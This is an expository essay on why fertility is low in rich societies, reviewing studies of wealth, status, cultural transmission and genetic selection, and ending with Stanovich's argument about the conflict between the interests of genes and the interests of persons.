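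Some of these negative links may come from combining groups that differ in other ways. Suppose that in the countryside poor women average four children and rich women five, while in the city poor women average two and rich women three. If 80% of poor women live in the countryside and 80% of rich women live in the city, poor women average 3.6 children overall and rich women 3.4, even though rich women have more children in both places. The overall averages alone would suggest that wealth reduces fertility. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* reports this kind of pattern among women past childbearing age. Their reproductive success was lowest in urban areas, but it rose with wealth within every region.

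Vining's problem may therefore be smaller than it looked in 1986, but it remains, because the rich usually have far fewer children than they could afford, even where they have more than the poor.

### The case for fewer, better-provided children

The anthropologist Ruth Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, imagines a "Darwinian demon" that reproduces at the maximum rate, and says that it would fail in the real world. Like a bird that lays too many eggs, it would have more young than it could feed. Biologists describe this problem as a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where "quality" means their ability to survive and reproduce.

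*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) uses a model in which the number of children equals the parents' income divided by what they spend on each child. A couple with 120 units of income can raise four children on 30 units each or two on 60. Which is better for the couple's fitness depends on how the extra 30 units affect a child's own reproduction.

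If parents have *N* children and each of these has *g* children on average, the parents have *N* × *g* grandchildren. Two children therefore beat four only if

2 × g₂ > 4 × g₄, or g₂ > 2 × g₄

where g₂ is the average for children from the family of two and g₄ the average for children from the family of four. Each of the two must leave more than twice as many offspring as each of the four. If the four have two children apiece, for example, the two must have more than four apiece.

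Where many children die, extra food or care for each child can make enough difference for a smaller family to leave more descendants. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care, and found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children reproduced. In rich countries today, nearly every child survives, whether it has one sibling or three, so spending more on each child can increase its reproduction only by helping it find a partner or have a larger family.

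Defenders of small families as a reproductive strategy reply that the benefit may take several generations to appear. Wealthy children can pass their wealth on, and a wealthy line might eventually outgrow a poor one. Suppose a couple has two children instead of four, and every later generation of their descendants has 10% more children per person than the descendants of a couple with four. The smaller line starts at half the size of the larger one, so it must double its relative size to catch up. That takes eight generations (1.1⁷ is 1.95 and 1.1⁸ is 2.14), or more than two hundred years.

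Having a small family to concentrate wealth can leave more descendants only if a later generation uses that wealth to raise more children. If each generation of heirs also has a small family to keep the fortune together, the line never catches up. James Boone and Karen Kessler suggested in 1999 that the benefit might instead come during rare disasters, such as famines and epidemics, which high-status families are more likely to survive than their neighbours.

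*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* observes that many early attempts to explain low fertility were theoretical. It adds that behavioural ecologists usually assume behaviour is close to the best available, but seem to have assumed the opposite about industrial populations and studied them less as a result. Models can show that small families would leave more descendants under certain conditions, but finding out whether they do requires counting grandchildren.

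### Men in Albuquerque

In a 1995 paper, Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues tested whether men had the number of children that would give them the most grandchildren. They interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. If small families were the best strategy, the number of grandchildren should have peaked among men with two or three children and fallen among men with more.

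Kaplan and Lancaster report that the men with the most grandchildren were those with the most children, more than twelve, whereas the most common number of children was two. Children from larger families tended to get less education and earn less, but they had as many children of their own as anyone else, so dividing money among more children did not reduce the parents' fitness. Ulrich Mueller published similar results in 2001 from other groups, including American military personnel and German physicians.

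Fathers of thirteen are rare and probably unusual in other ways. Some may have belonged to religious communities that encouraged large families, and some may have had children with several women. The number of grandchildren they had is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if an ordinary father of two had had four. The Albuquerque study also stopped at grandchildren, so it could not rule out a benefit of small families in later generations, and it relied on what men said in interviews. Records covering whole populations over several generations are better suited to both problems.

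### Four generations from Uppsala

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed a cohort of 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants, to the end of 2009. They used Swedish parish archives and national registers, and also had data on the social position of the cohort's parents and how many children those parents had. The parents had 3.2 children on average, the cohort had 1.7, and the cohort's children had 1.8.

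Growing up in a small family clearly helped children succeed. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two had higher school marks, by about a third of a standard deviation, and higher incomes, by about a fifth. The gap in university entrance was even larger. Parents of high social position gained most from having few children, perhaps because they could pay for things the Swedish state did not provide to everyone, such as extra tuition. The advantages faded over the generations but still reached the parents' great-grandchildren. The size of the original family accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education among the children, 1.1% among the grandchildren and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren.

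Goodman and colleagues then looked for a corresponding benefit in survival, marriage and number of offspring. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young. But later descendants whose ancestors had kept their families small were no more likely to survive or marry, and they had no more children.

Counting descendants in 2009 raises a difficulty, because some lines were further along than others. Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated how many children each living descendant could still expect to have, given his or her age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and added up the results. Suppose that a woman born in 1920 had, in 2009, a son of 62 who would have no more children, two granddaughters who could each expect 1.2 more, and two newborn great-grandsons who could each expect 1.8.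 Her score would be

(0.5 × 0) + (2 × 0.25 × 1.2) + (2 × 0.125 × 1.8) = 1.05

This estimates how many more times her living descendants will pass on her genes.

In Uppsala, scores rose in an almost straight line with the number of children and did not level off even for the largest families. If small families were the best strategy, scores should have been highest for people with a moderate number of children. The same was true of the number of grandchildren, and this held for people from both high and low social positions. For two children to leave more descendants than four, each of the two would have to leave more than twice as many as each of the four. But people who came from families of seven or more had slightly higher scores than people from families of one or two, by 0.12 of a standard deviation, even though more of them died in childhood.

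The number of children a person had accounted for 71% of the variation in the final score. That figure overstates how well the number of children predicts the score among parents, because roughly a quarter of the cohort had no children and were therefore certain to score zero. The straight-line relationship is better evidence because it also covers the choice most couples face, between two children and three or four.

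### Slow lines and fast lines

People from richer families in Uppsala had slightly more children than people from poorer ones, and about the same number of grandchildren per child, but fewer great-grandchildren by 2009. Goodman and colleagues traced this to later parenthood. People from richer families started having children 1.4 years later than people from poorer ones, and their descendants also started later, so many of the great-grandchildren had not yet been born.

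Whether having children later lowers fitness depends on whether the population is growing. Suppose two lines have the same number of children per person, but one has a new generation every 25 years and the other every 30. In 150 years the faster line goes through six generations and the slower one through five. If each generation is 20% larger than the last, the faster line ends up 3.0 times its original size and the slower one 2.5 times. If each generation is 20% smaller, the faster line shrinks to 26% of its original size and the slower one to 33%. In a country with fertility below replacement, having children earlier without having more of them can speed up a line's "trajectory towards extinction", as Goodman and colleagues put it.

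Postponing children therefore does not always reduce genetic fitness. But people who start late often have fewer children in total, which reduces their fitness whether the population is growing, stable or shrinking.

### What the Swedish records leave open

People who have many children may also pass on whatever led them to do so, such as a religion, a fondness for family life or certain genes. *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced* (Yirka, 2014) describes a study of twins born between 1915 and 1929. Researchers at the University of Queensland found a genetic link between how many children and how many grandchildren people had.

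Such a resemblance could hide an effect of having more siblings. Each additional sibling might slightly reduce the number of children a person has, but parents of large families might also pass on a wish for large families, which would cancel out the reduction. A couple who wanted two children and had four might then gain fewer grandchildren than the Swedish figures suggest. They would still gain some unless the extra siblings halved the number of children each child went on to have, and an effect that large is unlikely to have stayed hidden.

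The resemblance doesn't distort measurements of a heritable disposition's fitness. If a genetic tendency to have more children also leads to more grandchildren, it is spreading, whether those grandchildren exist because their parents were well cared for or because their parents inherited the same tendency.

The Uppsala study covers people born in one part of Sweden, a country with low inequality and a generous welfare state. Goodman and colleagues expect small families to bring larger social advantages in countries without such support. They think their findings on reproduction may also apply in other rich countries, because studies of two generations elsewhere agree with them. Sweden had no famine or invasion between 1915 and 2009, so the study can't test the idea that high status is an advantage in disasters. Small families might still leave more descendants after further generations or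 in a catastrophe. However, the Swedish records show no sign of such a benefit emerging, and social advantages that have nearly vanished by the third generation are unlikely to lead to extra children several generations later.

Competition among siblings may also be mainly a modern concern. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* says that in developing populations, the best evidence for it comes from cities and the more economically developed groups. Children there need long and expensive schooling and do little work to support themselves. The review suggests that evolutionary anthropologists may have found the trade-off so appealing because most of them come from such societies. The harm from having an additional child thus seems easiest to detect where it affects children's schooling and income and has the least effect on whether they live to have children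 of their own.

### Richer men and relative fitness

In *Is Fertility After the Demographic Transition Maladaptive?* (2018), the sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft argues that researchers have been too quick to call low fertility a failure. Fitness is relative, because selection depends on each type's share of the next generation. A woman who has two children increases her genes' share of the population in a country where the average is 0.8, but reduces it in one where the average is six.

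Vining would have agreed that relative fitness is what matters. He had compared richer and poorer people within the same societies, and he titled his 1987 reply to a commentary on his paper *Relative fitness is enough*. Hopcroft challenges him more directly on the facts. She points out that few demographic studies measure men's fertility separately from women's. When researchers do so, she reports, men with more wealth and higher personal incomes have more children than other men, even in countries with very low fertility. She concludes that men appear to be maximizing their fitness within the constraints of modern society.

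The Uppsala records partly support her. Sons of parents with high social position had more children than sons of parents with low social position, mostly because fewer of them were childless. Kaplan and Lancaster, however, maintain that higher earners have no more children than lower earners, even in well-controlled studies. Combining data on men and women can't fully explain the disagreement, because they rely partly on the Albuquerque survey, whose interviewees were all men. Differences between countries, generations and measures of status may explain some of the disagreement.

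Even if Hopcroft is right about the link, it doesn't follow that rich men maximize their fitness. Suppose that in some country rich men have 2.2 children on average and poor men 1.6. The rich men's genes are becoming more common. But if a rich man with two children could have raised five, and each of the five would have had as many children as each of his two did, he has given up more than half of the grandchildren he could have had. To find out whether he is maximizing his fitness, researchers have to compare the number of descendants he has with the number he could have had, not with the number poorer men have. The studies in Albuquerque and Uppsala come closer to this comparison because researchers looked at what happened to the descendants of people with larger families.

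Hopcroft's finding is more useful as evidence about status. If rich men have more children because poor men more often fail to find a partner, then pursuing money and rank still helps men reproduce, as Alexander would have expected, and Vining was wrong to think the old link between status and reproduction had broken entirely.

Hopcroft is more cautious about women and leaves open whether their low fertility is maladaptive. She finds that completed family size varies little with women's status in societies with very high or very low fertility, and varies more where fertility is falling quickly. The large differences by education among American women in 1990 don't fit this pattern well, although some of those women had not finished having children and education is only one measure of status. The Uppsala results apply to women as well as men, and suggest that women who stopped at one or two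 children had fewer descendants than they would have had if they had had more children.

Kaplan and Lancaster also mention some evidence that high-status men in modern societies have more sexual encounters than other men but not more children. If the evidence is sound, contraception has probably broken one of the links between status and reproduction.

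## Why fertility is low and whether selection will raise it

If small families don't leave more descendants in the long run, reproductive advantage can't explain why they have become normal. Contraception makes small families easier to have, but people also have to want them. Evolutionary researchers have suggested that parents have fewer children because they are investing more in each one, competing for status, copying successful people, or seeing too little of their relatives. In each explanation, people pursue a somewhat different goal other than fitness.

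The causes may also have changed over time. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, distinguishes between the origin, spread and persistence of low fertility. The reason lawyers in one city began stopping at two children may differ from the reason farmers later did the same, and from the reason the farmers' great-grandchildren still don't have more.

### Investing in children's skills

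Hillard Kaplan traces low fertility to parental behaviour that evolved among foragers. Hunting and gathering take years to learn, so selection favoured parents who fed and taught their children for a long time. Kaplan calls the resulting strength, skill and knowledge "embodied capital". A forager's child who already hunts well probably gains little from further lessons, but in a wage economy parents can always pay for more schooling, and employers reward it.

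Food and births also used to be more closely connected. A well-fed woman conceives more easily, so for a forager a good year could lead to another baby without anyone deciding to have one. A couple with contraception and a salary can spend the extra income from a good year on school fees instead of having another child.

Other changes also favor having fewer children. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* points out that fewer relatives are now available to look after children. Parents can also invest more confidently in a child who is unlikely to die.

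On this account, parents evolved to want capable children who do well in life, and to invest in them, because such children once left many more descendants. That desire is a poor guide to fitness where additional schooling raises a child's income but doesn't give the parents more grandchildren, as in Albuquerque and Uppsala. It now leads parents to have fewer children than they could successfully raise.

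### Competing for status

Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper (2016), in *Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility*, add social status to this account. In their mathematical model, conditions like those in modern economies lead parents to invest more in both skills and status, and fertility falls substantially. It falls most where inequality is high and competition for status is intense. Hooper says the steepest declines have occurred where people compete hard for jobs and can display their status through a huge variety of consumer goods (quoted in Emory University, 2016).

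Status differs from skill because it is relative. Being able to read is useful however many other people can read, but only a tenth of applicants can be in the top tenth. Suppose a university admits the top tenth, and parents can pay tutors to improve a child's chances. A couple who have two children instead of three can spend 50% more on each, which moves their children up the ranking. If every couple does this, they all have one fewer child and no child's rank improves.

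A desire for status could therefore reduce fertility a great deal without making anyone better off. That desire may also be harder to satisfy than it used to be. A person in a band of fifty could become known to everyone as the best storyteller or the second-best hunter, but people in a large city can almost always find someone richer to compare themselves with.

The role of inequality is less clear. *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* observes that wealth inequality is usually lower for a time during and after the fall in fertility than it was before, so high inequality alone can't explain why fertility falls. A defender of the model could reply that fertility depends on how many people are able to compete. A peasant could not become a lord by having fewer children, however unequal the two were, whereas a clerk's daughter may become a doctor if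 her parents can afford the training. Researchers would then need a measure of competition separate from the distribution of wealth.

*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) suggests one way to separate the effect of social comparison from the effects of income and housing. If social comparison reduces the desire for children, people who are more exposed to evaluation and comparison should intend to have fewer, even if they have the same salary and the same size of flat as people who are less exposed.

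### Copying successful people

People learn much of what they do from others, which saves them working everything out for themselves. Researchers who study cultural evolution call the tendency to copy admired people prestige bias. A young hunter who copies the best hunter's arrows, diet and morning routine doesn't need to know which of these matters, but he may also copy useless or harmful habits. If admired people have small families, others may adopt small families along with the rest of their way of life.

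Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd have proposed a reason why admired people would have small families. Far fewer people can head a company than can become parents, and competing for such positions takes time that could have gone into raising children. Those who win also influence more people than a parent does. For example, a teacher with one child of her own may pass on her values to several hundred pupils.

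A preference for small families can spread this way even though its holders have fewer children. Suppose that 10% of a population prefers small families and has two surviving children per couple, while the rest have four. If all children adopted their parents' preference, the share preferring small families would fall to 5.3% in the next generation. But if those who prefer small families also won over 10% of everyone else's children, their share would rise to 14.7%. Winning over 5% of those children would be enough to hold it steady.

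Schools play a central role in several of the models that Colleran reviews. In a model by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman, a preference for small families can spread even if parents don't pass it on. If parents are slightly more likely to pass on a taste for education, their children will learn more from people outside the family, and the preference can spread along with the schooling. In a related model, groups with little education adopt small families sooner if they are in contact with more educated groups. This contact effect would help explain why low fertility often spreads to poorer neighbours who share a language or religion. It also fits the large families of Old Order Anabaptists, such as the Amish, who live in the United States but keep apart from most of its culture.

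Colleran raises two difficulties with such models. Many assume that people of high status have fewer children, so they may explain how low fertility spreads but not how it began. It is also hard to tell whether people are just copying others or have weighed the benefits. A couple who imitate a lawyer's two-child family may be following a fashion, or may have concluded that children from families like that do better.

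If the copying account is right, people need not have any goal about family size. They want to live as respected people do, and they have few children as a result.

### Losing touch with relatives

Lesley Newson and her colleagues propose that relatives encourage each other to have children slightly more than friends and colleagues do. In a village where most conversations are between relatives, this encouragement helps maintain customs that favour large families. When people move away for work and school, they talk mostly to people who have no genetic interest in whether they reproduce, and the customs gradually change. For instance, couples may come to believe that every child needs a bedroom, and decide against a third child because they have only three bedrooms.

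Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, tested whether kinship affects advice about having children. Each of 379 women read one of 16 versions of a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman, Barbara, whether to have a baby. Barbara was Nicola's mother in half the versions and her friend in the rest. The versions also varied Nicola's age, how much help she would have, and how conventional her choice would be. In one version, she and her husband had successful careers and feared that a baby would spoil their happy marriage. Participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion.

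Women who had played the mother were more likely to favour whichever choice was better for Nicola's reproductive success, whether that was having a baby soon or waiting. Roles were assigned at random, so the women who played mothers were not simply those who were keener on babies. But the participants were volunteers, mostly from Britain, responding to an invented story, and real mothers may give different advice. The experiment also does not show that a loss of contact with relatives caused fertility to fall.

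In 1989 Paul Turke had already linked low fertility to the loss of relatives, but for a more practical reason. He thought couples have fewer children when they expect less help raising them. Turke doubted that people have a strong desire to conceive, apart from their desire for sex, but he considered raising healthy and competitive children one of the strongest conscious goals. He therefore expected couples without relatives nearby to concentrate on one or two children, even if they had plenty of money.

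Colleran cautions that relatives do not always favour more births, since their interests often conflict. A grandmother may want more grandchildren from one daughter and more help at home from another. Still, the goal people have in Newson's account is closer to fitness than the goals in the other accounts. A woman who hopes for grandchildren cares about reproduction beyond her own children, even if she stopped at two herself.

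### A test in rural Bangladesh

These explanations overlap, and all of them predict that educated people in cities will have small families. In a 2013 study, the anthropologist Mary Shenk and her colleagues therefore compared rival explanations on a single set of data from an area of rural Bangladesh. Births per woman there fell from 6.7 in 1966 to 2.6 in 2010 (Yirka, 2013, *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable*).

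The researchers had records on about 250,000 people, going back to 1966, and interviewed 799 women aged 20 to 64 who had been married for at least five years. Medical News Today reports that they grouped 64 factors related to family size under three explanations. The first was that parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. The second was that children have become more expensive, and that investing in them and in oneself brings greater returns. The third was that people learn new ideas about family size and contraception from others.

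Shenk's team built statistical models from each group of factors and compared how well they accounted for the differences between women. In such comparisons, a model scores better for fitting the data and worse for each added factor, because a model with enough factors can fit almost anything. The economic models did best, both for the number of children born and for the number who survived. The team also found signs that the causes reinforce each other.

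This is better evidence than a study that tests only one explanation, but it doesn't rule out cultural influence. Education counts as an economic factor if it leads to a better job, and as a cultural one if it exposes a girl to new ideas. A comparison between women may also miss a change that affects all of them. If everyone in the district came to regard two children as normal in the same decade, that belief would lower fertility without explaining why one woman had more children than her neighbour.

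The success of the economic models doesn't show that parents were maximizing their fitness. A mother who has two children so that she can educate both is responding sensibly to costs and benefits, but the benefits she wants may be her children's comfort and security.

In a survey of economic research, Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues conclude that the factors behind fertility decisions in rich countries today differ in kind from those of earlier decades, and that several of the old statistical patterns have weakened or disappeared.

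### The case for a recovery

Whatever caused fertility to fall, people who have more children in present conditions contribute more to the next generation. If their children also tend to have more children, average fertility should eventually rise. Vogl quotes the economist Theodore Bergstrom, who wrote in 1995 of the "disquieting possibility" that low Western birth rates are not a long-run equilibrium. Mace notes that researchers still disagree about how long culture can sustain behaviour that reduces fitness.

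Parents and children tend to have families of similar size, but the link is modest. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a nineteenth-century study of the British upper classes in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21 across samples. Most studies of rich countries find that the link later grew stronger or held steady, but in France it weakened. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related* reports that the link halved among French women between the birth cohorts of the late 1920s and the 1960s, after allowing for social and economic differences.

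Part of the resemblance may be genetic. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) cites a heritability of about 0.15, from a study of the intervals between births. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) gives 0.2 to 0.4 as the usual range of estimates for low-fertility countries. It also reports that heritability among Danish women was close to zero before fertility fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 while it was falling.

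The heritability of family size may have risen because new conditions made existing genetic differences matter more. Before effective contraception, a married woman who longed for children and one who was indifferent to them might each have had seven. With contraception, the first might have three and the second none. If their feelings differ partly for genetic reasons, contraception allows selection to act on a desire that previously had little effect on family size.

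Collins and Page use a standard equation from animal and plant breeding to estimate how fast fertility would rise:

Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, Δf is the change in *f* over five years, h² is heritability, *g* is the number of five-year periods in a generation, and θ is the average number of children in a child's family. If one woman has no children, another has two and a third has four, the average woman has two. But two of the six children are in a family with two children and four are in a family with four, so the average child is in a family with (2 × 2 + 4 × 4)/6 = 3.3 children. θ is larger than *f* because women with no children have nobody to inherit their traits.

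Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births occur independently at a constant average rate, so θ is always one more than *f*. With a heritability of 0.3 and six five-year periods in a generation, fertility rises by 0.3/6 = 0.05 per period. A country that began at 1.5 would reach the replacement level of 2.1 in sixty years.

Adding this equation to the United Nations' forecasting method raised the median forecast for Europe at the end of the century from 1.83 to 2.46 children per woman. The forecast for world population in 2100 rose from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. A heritability of 0.15 would halve the speed of the recovery in fertility.

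The equation describes what selection would do if nothing else changed, but much else has changed. Japan's fertility rate should have risen by about 0.05 every five years, but it fell to a record low in 2025. A decade of decline doesn't refute a forecast for 2100, but it shows that other influences can easily outweigh selection in the short run. Collins and Page acknowledge that new technology or new ways of life could delay the recovery, but argue that people who still have large families despite careers, wealth and contraception may be hard to discourage, so any new influence would have to be different from these.

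*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models how cultural change can lower fertility and selection can raise it again. In its simpler model, most people would prefer a life with few children but have never seen anyone live that way. When somebody does, the new way of life spreads quickly and fertility collapses. The minority who don't want that life go on having large families, and their descendants, who mostly share their preference, eventually become the majority.

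In a second model, new ways of life keep appearing. A family that has resisted the attraction of a career may not resist travel, or something nobody has invented yet. Children's preferences also differ more from their parents', so the descendants of large families no longer reliably want large families themselves. Low fertility can then persist as long as new attractions appear quickly enough.

### How many children stay

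The case for a recovery is easiest to see in a religious community with large families. Suppose that such a group makes up 1% of a population and doubles in every generation, while everyone else shrinks to 0.8 of their previous number. After five generations the group has grown to 32 times its original size and the rest have shrunk to about a third of theirs. The group's share is

(0.01 × 2⁵) / (0.01 × 2⁵ + 0.99 × 0.8⁵) = 0.32 / 0.644

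or about half. If a generation lasts 27 years, this takes about 135 years.

This assumes that no child leaves. If a fifth of each generation leaves, the group grows by a factor of only 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 per generation. After five generations it makes up about a quarter of the population, or 22% once the leavers are counted in the wider population, with its lower fertility. If half of each generation leaves, the group doesn't grow at all, and its share reaches 3% only because the rest of the population shrinks.

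A group can therefore grow without converts only if its net reproduction multiplied by the proportion of children who stay is greater than one. Even with fertility above replacement, a group that would grow by a fifth each generation if everyone stayed will shrink if a fifth of its children leave, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. Researchers studying such a group would find that people from large families had more children than others, even while the group was heading for extinction.

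The fertility of such groups may also fall. In 46 of 48 developing countries surveyed, women born more recently have had fewer children by age thirty. In the United States, women who attend religious services have more children than women who don't, but completed fertility fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The proportion of Americans who describe themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

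These are strong reasons to doubt that population growth must resume, but weaker reasons to doubt that selection is changing people, because genes associated with larger families can become more common even while the population shrinks.

A religious community could grow to dominate a country without any change in the genes that affect people's desires. Its children may want large families because of how their parents raised them, and those who leave may adopt their new neighbours' habits within a few years.

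### Genetic selection today

The best direct evidence of genetic selection comes from studies that combine DNA with family records. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical associations between hundreds of thousands of genetic variants and years of schooling. The score accounted for only 3.7% of the variation in schooling among Icelanders, so it is a very weak predictor of any individual's schooling.

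People with higher scores had slightly fewer children. An increase of one standard deviation in the score went with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Women in the study averaged 2.84 children, and a mother provides half of each child's genes, so mothers changed the average score of the next generation by about

−0.084 / (2 × 2.84) = −0.015 standard deviations

Fathers contributed a further change of about −0.010. After accounting for people with high scores also having their children later, Kong and colleagues estimated that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation would take a thousand years. They think the full genetic component of educational attainment, which the score only partly captures, could be declining two or three times as fast. Actual schooling in Iceland rose enormously over the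 same period, which shows that it depends much more on schools and customs than on this genetic change.

Time spent in education does not fully explain why these people had fewer children, because the association remained when the researchers compared women with the same amount of schooling. It came mainly from early births, and when the researchers excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the score had no relation to how many children women had. Selection in Iceland thus seems to have favoured whatever led some people to become parents very young, which may or may not have been a stronger desire for children.

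*Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, a 2024 review, also reports selection in present-day populations for genetic variants associated with earlier first births in women and with less education in both sexes.

The direction of selection can differ between men and women. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) used population registers to study Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had the most children throughout, averaging 0.4 more than women with a university-level education. Among men born since the 1950s, the more educated had more children. Registers are less reliable for fathers, and if they miss the children of poorly educated men in particular, the real advantage of educated men is smaller. The study also measured schooling, not genes, so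 it doesn't show how much genetic change results.

Selection can also reverse over time. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (2025) describes about 15,000 English wills showing that the richest men once left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. Because that link has since reversed in much of the world, a trait that helped people become rich could have spread for centuries and then begun to decline.

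Birth control may also weaken selection, because differences in family size shrink when nearly everyone has one or two children. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues that it has. But much depends on how many people have no children. Selection on family size requires variation, and there is none if everyone has two children but a good deal if a third of people have none and the others have two or three.

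Estonia's history shows how small these effects are compared with those of social change. Its fertility was below replacement by the late 1920s and was the lowest in the world in 1950, but by the late 1980s it was higher than in any major region of Europe. Meitern and Hõrak mention job security, state support for parents, and a housing shortage in which young married couples with children had a much better chance of getting a flat. The population's genes could not have changed enough in forty years to cause that rise, let alone the decline that followed.

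### What selection would favour

Given enough time, selection could still reduce the divergence between human goals and fitness. It would favour any heritable trait that leads to more surviving children in present conditions. Candidates include a stronger longing for a baby, a lack of interest in long education, carelessness with contraception, and a tendency to remain in the religion of one's parents. Selection would favour such traits whether people had more children because they wanted them or because they failed to use contraception reliably.

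None of these traits is a desire for fitness. A longing for babies would give a woman little reason to care whether her brother had any, and carelessness with contraception would not lead a man to donate to a sperm bank. Selection would also adapt their descendants to the conditions in which the traits spread. If most people later used ten-year contraceptive implants, carelessness would lose much of its effect on fertility, and selection would have to start over with some other trait.

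## Stanovich on the interests of genes and the interests of persons

Carelessness with contraception could spread through a population even if it made careless people miserable, because selection depends on how many children people leave rather than how well their lives go. A trait can therefore be good for a person's genes but bad for the person. Stanovich argues in *The Robot's Rebellion* that people can recognize such conflicts and settle them in their own favour. His title refers to the knowledge and changes in thinking that would let people define their own goals.

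Stanovich and the psychologist Richard West had set out much of the argument in 2000, in an article published with replies from other researchers. They returned to the subject in *Evolutionary versus instrumental goals: How evolutionary psychology misconceives human rationality* (2003).

### A robot with a frozen passenger

The robot comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Prospect retells in its review of the book. Suppose you want your body frozen for 500 years, in the hope that doctors can then revive you. A building could keep you cold, but a war or a flood might destroy it, so you design a robot to carry you around and keep you safe. Because you can't foresee every danger, you make the robot intelligent enough to find its own solutions. It is still only a tool, and it should sacrifice itself if necessary, for example by handing you over to a better robot.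 But a robot that can think for itself may develop its own aims, and these may conflict with sacrificing itself for you.

In the analogy, people are the robots and genes are the passengers. The story shows why a designer can't dictate everything a machine does if the machine must cope with situations the designer didn't foresee. But the story is misleading if it suggests that a person who ignores the interests of her genes is betraying someone, as a rebelling robot would be. The frozen passenger made a plan and will die if the robot deserts him, whereas genes don't make plans or suffer when a couple decides not to have children.

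### Short and long leashes

Stanovich and West also compare people to a Mars rover, an example they take from Dennett and the psychologist Henry Plotkin. Someone flying a model aeroplane by radio can correct every movement. A controller on Earth can't do this with a rover on Mars, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes to get there. If the rover were heading for a cliff, the order to stop would reach it at least six minutes after its camera photographed the cliff. So the engineers had to give the rover some general goals and enough intelligence to steer itself.

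Genes affect behaviour with a much longer delay, because they influence how a brain develops and selection takes generations to change them. Fixed responses can work well where the same situation keeps recurring. A honeybee that stings an intruder may lose its sting and die, but it protects a hive of relatives that share many of its genes. Stanovich and West describe an animal that relies on fixed responses as on a short leash. A long-lived animal in changing surroundings needs a longer leash, meaning general goals and the ability to learn and plan. Humans have both kinds of control. They blink without thinking, but they also learn from reward and punishment, imagine the results of an action before trying it, and borrow methods of thinking from other people.

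Goals on a long leash have to be general. Stanovich and West joke that genes can't specify mating with a particular female at 6:57 p.m. on Friday, June 13, so people have a general liking for sex instead. People can satisfy that liking without reproducing, for example by using contraception. Stanovich and West compare the human brain to a rover that sometimes pursues its secondary goals at the expense of its main mission.

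The leash metaphor explains how a flexible mind could come to neglect reproduction, but not why it would serve the person instead. A rover that steers itself might just carry out its mission more efficiently. To show that human intelligence tends to favour the person over the genes, Stanovich needs to explain how the mind is organized and give evidence about what its parts do.

### The autonomous and analytic systems

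Stanovich divides the mind into autonomous systems and an analytic system. The autonomous systems work quickly, automatically and mostly without awareness. They allow people to recognize faces, understand speech and keep their balance. Some of these abilities are largely inherited, while others become automatic through practice. The analytic system is slower, takes one step at a time and can handle only a little information at once, but it can reason about hypothetical situations.

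Prospect gives the example of a diner who avoids a dish because he disliked it on his last visit. His autonomous systems have learned from experience, as an animal's would. But if he hears that the restaurant has a new chef, he can work out that the dish will probably be better this time and order it anyway, which Stanovich calls an override.

In 2000 he and West called the two kinds of processing System 1 and System 2, labels that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later made famous. They listed a dozen earlier theories that drew a similar distinction. They also proposed something new, that evolution has largely fixed the goals of System 1, whereas those of System 2 are more flexible and change as a person gains experience and evaluates them.

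They didn't think people should override their intuitions whenever possible. In an experiment that Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler published in 1991, people who were encouraged to analyse their judgements made worse decisions than people who weren't. Brain injuries suggest both systems are necessary. Damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex makes it hard for people to suppress automatic responses. Damage to another part deprives them of emotional signals that normally narrow their options, and they manage their lives badly even though their measured intelligence is intact.

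### Goals that serve genes, persons or both

Prospect explains that Stanovich distinguishes evolutionary rationality, acting in the interests of one's genes, from instrumental rationality, acting to achieve one's own goals. Most goals serve both the genes and the person. Someone who avoids walking into trees protects herself and any children she may yet have. Other goals serve only the genes. The clearest case is a bee defending its hive, but a human example is a man who fathers a child in an affair and loses his marriage and job as a result. Some goals serve only the person, such as sex with contraception or a good game of chess.

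The craving for sugar and fat is harder to classify. Prospect describes it as a goal of the genes that may endanger a person's health. But if the craving now leaves people with fewer descendants, it no longer serves their genes. The conflict is then between a person and an outdated mechanism, and someone who uses the analytic system to resist a chocolate bar may help her genes as well as herself.

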